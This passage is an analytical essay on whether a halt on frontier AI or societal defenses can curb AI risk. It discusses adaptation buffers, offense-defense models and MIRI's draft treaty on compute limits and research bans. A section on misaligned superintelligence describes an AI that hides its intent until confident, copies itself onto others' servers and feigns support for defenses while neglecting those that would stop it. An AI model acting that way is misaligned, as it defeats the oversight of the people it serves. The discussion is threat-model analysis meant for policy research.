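The plan doesn't include securing the weights against theft by a superpower, which could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. This leaves a gap, because a government that stole a dangerous model could later publish it or lose it to someone else.

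To show that controlling chips would work, they cite a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't show that a given level of performance will always need the same amount of compute. That amount has been falling severalfold each year, so chip controls might keep a new capability from terrorists at first but not later.

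### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner replied in April 2025. She agreed that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society was unprepared. But she rejected the conclusion that the only solution was to keep such AI out of circulation indefinitely.

Toner bases her reply on a distinction between two kinds of policy target, which she calls frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target aims at the most advanced systems, which few organizations can afford to build, so it can concentrate on the largest computing clusters. Preventing terrorism means targeting a fixed capability, because a terrorist who can make smallpox in a garage doesn't need the best model in the world.

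The same tool can be useful for limiting frontier development but not for stopping the spread of AI. Toner writes that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from putting eight in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands. She is similarly pessimistic about using location-tracking chips against terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

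Toner explains why fixed-capability targets get harder to hit by imagining a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, and the uranium needed less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is developing in this way. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

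The analogy is an argument against permanent restriction. During the first couple of years, relatively few people have the capability, and restricting it need not be so invasive.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner wants society to use that time. Her "adaptation buffer" begins when people can forecast fairly specifically what attackers will be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available. It can therefore begin before any model has the capability.

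This suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can postpone its end by keeping their newest models private for a while and releasing open versions later. Researchers can bring its beginning forward with better forecasts, for instance by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had recently reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. (She treats AI that helps experts design new pathogens as a separate threat.)

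Her suggestions for using the time include helping power and water companies change their security practices, and building the best available AI into widely used defensive software before attackers can get equally good models. Many of her other suggestions don't involve AI, such as testing wastewater for signs of an outbreak or having the police watch terrorist groups.

Some people told Toner that the frontier is what matters, because the best model can always defend against weaker ones. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but defenses also have to reach the people who need them. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she said that a teenager can attack with a new model soon after its release, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to update very old software. She therefore expects a dangerous transition period even if AI eventually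 favors defenders, and calls it naive to assume otherwise.

Toner lists several ways her strategy could fail. Buffers might be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. Someone might find a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking, which could end the buffer with little warning. She writes that she wouldn't like our chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

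In a 2025 interview, the 80,000 Hours host raised a related objection with Toner, that adapting to engineered pandemics might prove too hard and people would later conclude that stopping the spread had been the only option. Toner answered that stopping the spread would not work either. This is a good reply to someone who wants to restrict a capability that already exists. But if a capability can be neither contained nor defended against, the remaining option is not to develop it.

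Toner doesn't argue against that option, since her case leaves out both frontier policies and loss of control. She points out that people have long adapted to tools that criminals can misuse, but have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, though they worry at least as much about an AI takeover. When she questions them, they often turn out to want a delay of only a year or two, which she supports.

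### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion the same month but object to nonproliferation more broadly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policy should center on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares in advance, so that shocks are less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe.

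Much of what they recommend would be useful however AI develops. They would protect a free press and other foundations of democracy, bring more technical expertise into government, build early warning systems, and encourage developers to use AI to find flaws in their own software. They would also promote competition and open models so that defenders everywhere have good AI. They admit that these last policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

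They agree with Toner that restrictions would become more draconian as costs fell. They add that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply the models behind most applications, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it, much as computer worms could spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on secrecy would also have little protection once someone leaked the weights. And only researchers at those few companies would have the deep access to advanced models that safety research needs.

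Unlike Toner, "AI as Normal Technology" extends the argument to the frontier. It argues that even the high cost of training the best models is insignificant for a government, so nonproliferation would need unprecedented international coordination. A halt would need the same coordination, which makes it difficult but not impossible. The paper's reasons for not attempting a halt depend on its view that AI is a normal technology. It grants that if superintelligence were coming, limiting powerful AI to a handful of developers would be appealing and possibly even necessary. Someone who expects superintelligence can therefore accept most of the paper's argument and still favor a halt.

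Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, acknowledged that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government's record on this has been underwhelming. They think restrictions look attractive partly because the president can impose them alone.

### Why a halt is not automatically futile

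None of this shows that a halt would fail, because nobody can steal, publish or distill a model that does not exist. If existing capabilities are very hard to contain, that is a reason to act before the next one appears. Barnett argues that never training a catastrophically dangerous model would be far less burdensome than containing it. Once a model exists, a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

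Defenders of the inference can reply that a halt would target the frontier only at first. While the frontier is moving, regulators can keep watching the few developers at the front. A halt would fix the limit at one level of capability. If algorithms continue to improve, smaller and smaller groups will be able to exceed that level, and Toner's uranium analogy will begin to apply.

| Policy | What it targets | Whom regulators must watch | Effect of better algorithms |
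|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping virologist-level AI from terrorists | A fixed capability | Everyone who could train or run such a model | More people to watch every year |
| Pacing | The frontier | The leading developers | Small while the leaders stay ahead |
| A halt | The frontier at first, then a fixed level | The leading developers, then smaller ones | More people to watch every year unless research slows |

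Passing a stopped frontier would still be harder than catching up with a moving one, for two reasons. The small group would have no better model to learn from, so it could not use some of the savings that make catching up cheap. It would also have to find out for itself which methods worked.

How long a halt could hold depends on how fast algorithms improved while it was in force. Suppose the next dangerous capability needs 1,000 times as much training compute as anyone could use without inspectors noticing. If the requirement fell 10× a year, a hidden project could reach it in three years. At 3× a year it would take a little over six years, and at 1.5× about 17. (The factor of 1,000 is invented, and the calculation assumes that the amount of compute people can hide stays the same.)

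### Whether algorithms would keep improving

A halt would end the large training runs in which developers now test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much that would matter. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each one's original experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

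This is awkward for MIRI, where Barnett works, and it is some of the best evidence for the view that a halt would erode. But the estimates leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up at larger scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones was also growing about 2.5× a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Researchers with little compute would probably learn to use it better, though.

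Researchers under a cap might also invent something as important as the transformer without realizing it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that innovations that pay off mainly in large training runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

Such innovations might also be of little use to a small group that did recognize them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of progress. The usual one is

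C = A × T,

where C is an index of AI capabilities, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If a treaty held T constant, C would still rise without limit as A improved. In the other model, an extreme case, better algorithms raise C only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so a cap on T eventually stops progress altogether. The paper considers the usual model wrong for AI so far, but it also suggests that a long shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs.

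Barnett considers any model that can substantially help with AI research too dangerous to release, because running it could drive rapid progress without a large training run for inspectors to find. If people had already downloaded such a model when a halt began, it would be much harder to keep the frontier from advancing.

MIRI's Barnett writes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research, as well as limits on compute, to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that would be almost impossible to reverse. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), raises the question of what level of proliferation would make an "Off Switch" for AI development infeasible. Both sides therefore accept that AI could spread too far for a halt to work.

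### What each side has to show

Someone who calls a halt futile has to show that small groups or uncooperative governments could go beyond the frontier, not just catch up with it, using computing power that inspectors would miss. Falling costs for existing capabilities don't establish this. They also have to show that it would happen too soon for the delay to be worthwhile. Even a halt that failed after six years could have given people that time to improve defenses or learn how to control more capable AI.

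Advocates of a halt have to show that governments could find most of the world's advanced chips and slow the improvement of algorithms without imposing burdens their citizens would reject. They also have to explain how the halt would end safely, or how governments could keep lowering the limits for as long as it lasted. The halt would have to start before published models can do much of the research.

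Even a successful halt would leave today's models in circulation, and people would keep finding new ways to misuse them. Governments would still need the defenses that Toner and the others recommend, but those defenses would only have to handle what people could do with models no more capable than the halt allowed.

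## How good the defenses would have to be

Even if containment fails, defense may fail too, as some advocates of defense acknowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that their argument about misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

The amount of defense needed also varies from place to place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes weighing society's capacity to absorb harm against a model's abilities, the attackers likely to use it and the setting in which they would use it. On this view, the same model could be safe to publish in a well-prepared society but unsafe in another. But published weights reach every country, so the least prepared ones would bear much of the risk.

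### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offense–defense balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier, given what each side spends. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how this balance changes when both sides spend more. This matters for AI because it can greatly increase the work each side does, such as searching software for flaws. In simple models of a ground invasion and a cyberattack, they found that increased spending favors attackers at first and defenders later.

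They illustrate the idea with a country that builds a wall along its border. If the wall covers only half the border, invaders can go around it, so a complete wall gives much more than twice as much protection as half a wall. France's fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Their cyberattack model concerns flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found all the flaws, the number the attacker can expect to use is

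S = A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because attackers probably haven't found the same ones. In this model, his argument holds when both sides make little effort, but not when they make a great deal.

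Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Fully defending any one point stops an attack there.
- A defender who spends enough can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but does significant harm if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target and each side fires 10 missiles, one attacking missile gets through on average. If each side fires 100, ten get through. A ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

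Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result is not evidence that defenders will eventually win in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

### What the software model leaves out

The number of flaws is fixed in the model, but programmers add new ones whenever they change a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would decisively favor defenders if it let them find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous because more searching may help attackers at first, but different automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

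The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think many such companies have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and choose the most profitable targets. AI would weaken that protection by making each attack cheaper. In the formula above, a company that does nothing has D = 0, so attackers can use every flaw they find. That company never benefits from the later stage at which more spending favors defense, however much the attackers' effort grows.

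*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a model of cybersecurity in which the defender's advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. It uses a ratio R, which compares how much one more unit of offensive AI increases insecurity with how much one more unit of defensive AI reduces it. Defenders have the advantage when R is below 1. Offensive AI strengthens attacks directly, but it can also erode the defender's AI, and this second effect grows with the amount of defensive AI in use. R therefore rises as the defender invests. (A higher R means that the attacker's next dollar goes further, not that the attacker wins overall.)

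The two models probably suit different defenses. Once users install a patch, that flaw is gone, but a program that watches for suspicious behavior may become less useful as attackers learn to fool it. If so, Garfinkel and Dafoe's result supports spending on secure software more strongly than spending on AI monitors.

### Whether a defense is ready in time

A defense that would eventually work can still arrive too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that AI will probably be able to attack critical computer systems before AI has finished securing them.

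A defense is in time if it is deployed within the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widespread. If deployment takes longer than that, society is exposed for the difference. A defense that takes 18 months to deploy, with a buffer of 6 months, leaves society exposed for 12 months. The expected number of successful attacks is the exposure in years multiplied by the number of attempts a year and the chance that each one succeeds. With 20 attempts a year and a 5% chance of success, the expected number over those 12 months is one.

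All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The chance of success stays at 5% throughout.

| Case | Months to deploy | Buffer in months | Exposure in months | Attempts a year | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Longer buffer | 18 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Faster deployment | 9 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Shorter buffer | 18 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 1.3 |
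| More attackers | 18 | 6 | 12 | 60 | 3.0 |

Whether any of these results is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. A country could tolerate one attack that cut off power to a city for a day, but if each success could kill a million people, even an expected 0.25 successes would be far too many.

The calculation treats a defense as useless until everyone has it, which may look too pessimistic. Suppose power companies adopt it at a steady rate over the 18 months. A third of them will have it when the capability becomes widespread, and an average of a third will lack it over the following year. If attackers pick targets at random, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to about 0.33. If they look for companies that lack the defense, the number may hardly fall until the last companies have it.

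It also leaves out attacks that succeed after the defense is in place. If 0.5% of attempts still get through, 20 attempts a year would produce one success every ten years on average, the same number as in the year of exposure. An adequate defense against a catastrophic attack has to arrive early enough and be very reliable.

Deploying defenses slowly is not always dangerous, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing safeguards can remain adequate even when new capabilities arrive faster than people respond to them. The safeguards may already cover the new behavior, or a developer may hold a system back until better safeguards are ready. For instance, a hospital with backup equipment that never connects to a network might need no new defense when hacking tools improve.

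Defending in time is harder when new threats keep arriving. If one appeared every six months and each took 18 months to defend against, society would have to work on three defenses at once. A government with enough staff for only one would fall further behind every year. Kannegieter argues in Lawfare that the danger is seldom a single capability and more often change too fast for institutions to keep up with.

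### Many threats at once

Defenses that are each very good can still be inadequate together. Suppose AI creates ten independent threats, each with a 5% chance of defeating the defense against it. The chance that every defense holds is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. With 20 such threats, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64%. To keep the total chance for ten threats at 5%, each defense could have only about a 0.5% chance of failing.

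MIRI considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. It gives biological weapons as a possible example, and thinks superintelligence might add others, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. MIRI offers no calculation. If "overwhelmingly likely" means 95% and the threats are independent, there would have to be ten threats with a 26% chance each of defeating defense, or about 59 with a 5% chance each. On these assumptions, the claim requires either a long list of threats or some that are very hard to stop. The claim could still be true, since nobody knows how many such technologies a superintelligence could invent.

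If the threats are not independent, the chance that at least one of ten defenses fails could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, even if each has a 5% chance of failing. It would be 5% if all ten relied on one AI model and could fail only through a flaw in it, but then all ten would fail together. It would be 50% if no two defenses ever failed together. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in every case. Separate failures are the greater worry if any single failure would be fatal, but a shared flaw is worse if society could recover from one disaster but not ten.

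Several layers of defense against the same threat protect less when they share flaws. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. If the same weakness caused every failure, that figure would be 10%, and the second and third layers would add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm. It compares seven methods and seven ways they can fail to see how much the failures overlap.

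Success against one threat can't always make up for failure against another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "single domain theorem", which holds that if an attacker can win in one domain and that domain is sufficient for taking over, its defeats elsewhere don't matter. Buterin has argued in an interview that defenders can survive one domain that favors attackers, since cannons defeated castles without clearly making warfare as a whole easier for attackers. His argument works if defenders have another way to protect the same thing, as when an army protects a city whose walls are useless, but secure computers would not stop a virus from infecting people.

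### How a halt and defense can support each other

Slowing frontier AI development gives people no extra time to prepare for capabilities that are already widespread. For a capability that nobody has built, a one-year halt gives people an extra year to prepare, provided they can foresee what to prepare for and start work.

For example, suppose developers are six months away from a dangerous capability, which would become widespread six months after that. If the defense takes three years to deploy, society will be exposed for two years even if work starts today. A two-year halt beginning now would remove that exposure. The gain would be smaller if algorithms kept improving during the halt, because followers might then catch up faster once it ended. If they caught up immediately instead of in six months, six months of exposure would remain.

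Buterin, who also favors some delay, notes that some technologies for securing computer hardware would help governments verify a treaty on AI chips. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. Co-author Thomas Larsen said their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan also calls for making AI widely available during the slowdown.

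Delay is most valuable when a defense is possible but slow to deploy. If the defense would be ready in time anyway, delay adds little. If no defense is possible, a temporary halt only postpones the danger, unless people use the time to find another solution.

People might also waste the time. Kannegieter warns that adaptation buffers do not come with a strategy for using them well. Yudkowsky, replying to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), made much the same complaint as Buterin about the lack of investment in defenses after COVID-19. This is a serious objection to counting on a halt to make defenses adequate, and equally to counting on defenses without a halt.

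Governments could pursue both defense and a halt. In climate policy, 27% of finance goes to adaptation, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Repairing a water company's software and negotiating a treaty would mostly occupy different people, but both efforts compete for public money and legislators' attention. How to divide that money and attention depends partly on how likely a halt is to hold.

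Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and a halt would lower it to 8% if it held. If the halt failed, the chance would rise to 22%, perhaps because only secret or military projects had continued. (Buterin worries that militaries will exempt themselves from a treaty and that this may increase the risk.) With a 40% chance of holding, the halt would reduce the risk by 3.6 percentage points on average, and with a 30% chance, by 2.2 points. If the same effort spent on defense would reduce the risk by 3 points, the halt is the better choice in the first case and defense in the second. These numbers are also invented, but two people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about a halt in this way because they differ on how likely it is to hold.

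The comparison also has to include the downsides of a halt. MIRI lists the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, costs to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. It accepts these downsides because it thinks racing to superintelligence is much more dangerous. In *d/acc*, Buterin puts more weight on the harm from delaying technology, and expects whoever cheats most successfully to get ahead. But he also cites nuclear nonproliferation as a case where slowing a technology has worked so far.

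### Why a misaligned superintelligence is a harder opponent

An adaptation buffer exists because human attackers usually get a capability after the leading developers do. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could be the most advanced system in the world, in which case defenders might have no buffer. The system could also wait to attack until it was confident of winning, so estimates based on repeated attempts by human attackers would hardly apply to it.

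Buterin thinks defense is still possible as long as the superintelligence does not control the world's physical security forces, cannot disable every country's defenses by hacking them, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He argues that defenses need not guarantee victory, because a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This lowers the standard for defense against an AI with much to lose, but not against a terrorist willing to die.

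Defenders might also have no loyal AI to help them. Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that misaligned systems could conspicuously support many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. The researcher Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts to make their own list of the best projects, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant.

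*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also points out that an AI defending people on behalf of a company or government has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money and copy itself onto other people's servers. The defender may have more legitimate resources and the cooperation of the authorities, but it is unclear whether these would be enough.

Kokotajlo conceded that a trustworthy rival AI could block any particular method of attack, such as a bioweapon, if people prepared carefully. But he feared that a rival six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, given how long it takes to build physical infrastructure and how long an AI takeover might take.

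## 2025 to 2026: how advocates of a halt reply

Because MIRI doubts that any defense would hold against a misaligned superintelligence, its researchers have tried to work out how governments could stop everyone from building one. In November 2025 they published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they answered objections to it over the following year. They agree with proponents of defense that better algorithms, rival developers and published weights all spread AI, and the draft has provisions aimed at each.

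Advocates of a halt object to relying on defenses alone, but not to building them. MIRI says people should use the time a halt would give them partly to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

### What the draft agreement would do

The United States and China would have to lead, since most frontier development happens there. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the draft, the two governments would form a council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would organize inspections and adjust the limits. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

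Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and the training data. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and a run at that limit costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. People could keep using all existing models, however large. The technical body could exempt specialized systems such as medical software and self-driving cars.

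To make these limits enforceable, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip with 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. MIRI thinks this is possible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

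Inspectors would also check that nobody was using the declared chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the work. The owner would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

Members would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, and it thinks this might take decades.

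| What spreads AI | Main provisions against it | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Research ban, list of approved methods, limits that officials can lower | Methods people already know, and secret research |
| Better chips | Ban on research into more efficient AI chips | Chips already sold |
| Fast followers | US–Chinese leadership, chip tracking, export controls, enforcement against outsiders | Secret projects and countries that refuse to join |
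| Open weights | No training of dangerous models, and a cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing ones | Every model already released |

### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late. Inspectors can check the amount of compute in advance, but a limit on compute becomes less effective as better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

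If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after ln(10)/ln(r) years a run of 10^24 FLOP will match what originally took 10^25. At 3× a year, the rate MIRI used in the draft, that takes 2.1 years. At Scher's estimate of 60×, it takes about 7 months.

Matching an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP would not in itself create a new danger, because the agreement lets people keep the models they have. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The limit fails more seriously when a permitted run can produce a model better than any that exists. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit. A permitted run would match them after 5.7 years if training efficiency improved 3× a year, or after 1.5 years at 60×. Progress beyond that point would probably be slower, because 60×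 is the rate for catching up with existing models.

The same trend would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. To keep giving the protection it gives today, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in two and a half years if the trend runs at 3× a year, or in eight months at 60×. Eventually the limit would cover ordinary home computers. MIRI is unsure whether anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

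This is its main reason for restricting research, a step it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". Its second reason is that progress can come suddenly, as when the transformer cut compute needs by an estimated 7.2×, about two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Officials might not have time to lower the limits after a jump like that, as they would if compute needs fell slowly. The third is that researchers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips, and then limits on chips would do little good.

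### How far limits on chips would slow research

Barnett's 2025 study of 36 algorithmic innovations suggests that tracking chips would not be enough, because researchers don't need large numbers of them to improve algorithms. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only to test one component, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

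Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute in total. Many were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could know the result would be the same without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across machines used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, and about two-thirds within the limits of 16 H100s and 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's draft. MIRI accepts that its chip controls, even if they worked perfectly, would have blocked only about a third of these innovations. Barnett similarly thinks American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

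He wrote that governments might still be able to manage algorithmic progress by combining caps with legal restrictions. Caps might also matter more in future, because a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s to develop if past growth continued. But he studied only pre-training methods from companies that publish them. The leading American laboratories keep most of theirs secret, and much recent progress has come from post-training, so his sample may be a poor guide to what researchers could still discover under a cap.

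MIRI's plan also has to restrict research, since controls on chips would not be enough. MIRI is hopeful because few people do the research that matters. It counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and guesses that if the 500 most important stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also guesses informally that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most researchers and investors would obey the law, and those who didn't would have trouble raising money.

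The table shows how long the 10^24 limit would take to weaken tenfold if research slowed by these amounts. It assumes that one-tenth of the effort produces one-tenth of the progress.

| Speed of algorithmic progress under a ban | Starting from 3× a year | Starting from 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| One-third | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| One-tenth | 21 years | 5.6 years |

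That assumption favors the ban, because the remaining researchers would probably concentrate on the most promising ideas. But they could not publish openly or test their ideas in large runs on monitored chips. If the slower estimates of progress are right, even a leaky research ban could keep the limit useful for a long time. At 60×, the ban would have to be very effective to last a decade.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Keeping track of 500 people would then achieve much less. AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones that run on home hardware are much harder to find than a human expert. Scher sees only one advantage, which is that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

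### Getting more out of a permitted model

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that models that reason at length before answering could undermine rules based on training compute. A developer could train a model just under the limit and then use a lot of compute to run it.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for this effect in published benchmark results. Longer reasoning raised scores by less and less until they leveled off. Models with more training compute still did better at any given length of answer. On a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the scores that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with about 111,000. According to the study, making up for 10 times less training compute generally takes 25 times more compute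 to run the model, though the two token counts imply a ratio closer to 14.

Larger models also gained more from extra reasoning on the harder tests. OpenAI released two models on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. Each additional token of reasoning helped the larger model about five times as much on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. A cap on training would therefore probably restrain AI most on difficult work, which includes most of what MIRI worries about.

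Developers can also have a model reason at length and then train its successor on the best results. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies already do this in a repeating cycle, but found that the cost of producing such training data was falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that limits on training compute are still useful, provided officials account for what a permitted model could do with more time to reason.

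### Countries that refuse and projects that hide

The most common objection to a halt is that somebody will ignore it. To deal with countries outside the agreement, MIRI relies mainly on their need for chips. Members would get supervised access to AI hardware, and poorer countries would get help with the costs of monitoring. A country that stayed out would struggle to replace its old chips, because no other supplier could make comparable ones. MIRI concedes that outsiders could keep improving algorithms until they needed fewer chips, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years.

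Its historical examples are North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions after building nuclear weapons, and Iran, whose nuclear program other countries have repeatedly sabotaged. They show that governments will go to great lengths to stop a dangerous program. But North Korea still has the bomb, and the world has been able to live with that failure. If a single superintelligence would be fatal, as MIRI assumes, a halt would have to work better than nuclear nonproliferation has.

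Members might also cheat. MIRI replies that a serious project would need chips and skilled people, and that intelligence agencies, inspectors and informants would be looking for both. But one of its researchers guesses that computing power equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring at first. At the speed MIRI assumes for its 16-chip limit, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the legal maximum, in about four months.

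The danger is smaller if the missing chips belong to many owners. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a single data center of about 10,000 H100s, and the number of hidden chips should fall as they wear out. But scattered chips can work together to some extent. In a 2026 simulation study, MIRI's Robi Rahman found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit without using any cluster large enough to require monitoring. Doing so would be expensive, but not prohibitively so for someone determined to build frontier AI. Rahman concludes that governments also need to track chips, limit unregistered hardware and protect whistleblowers.

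One reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel with plenty of money and experience evading governments from building superintelligence once everyone else had stopped. MIRI replied that governments would keep chips from cartels the way they keep weapons materials from terrorists, and that few people have the necessary skills. This answer is reasonable while frontier AI needs thousands of chips and rare expertise, but it would be weak if algorithms improved enough for a small team to build such systems with a few dozen chips.

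MIRI also relies on deterrence. It argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be willing to destroy another country's data centers to prevent it, and that potential cheaters would know this. Like deterrence by sabotage, this works only if the other side believes the threat.

### Surveillance and the power to enforce

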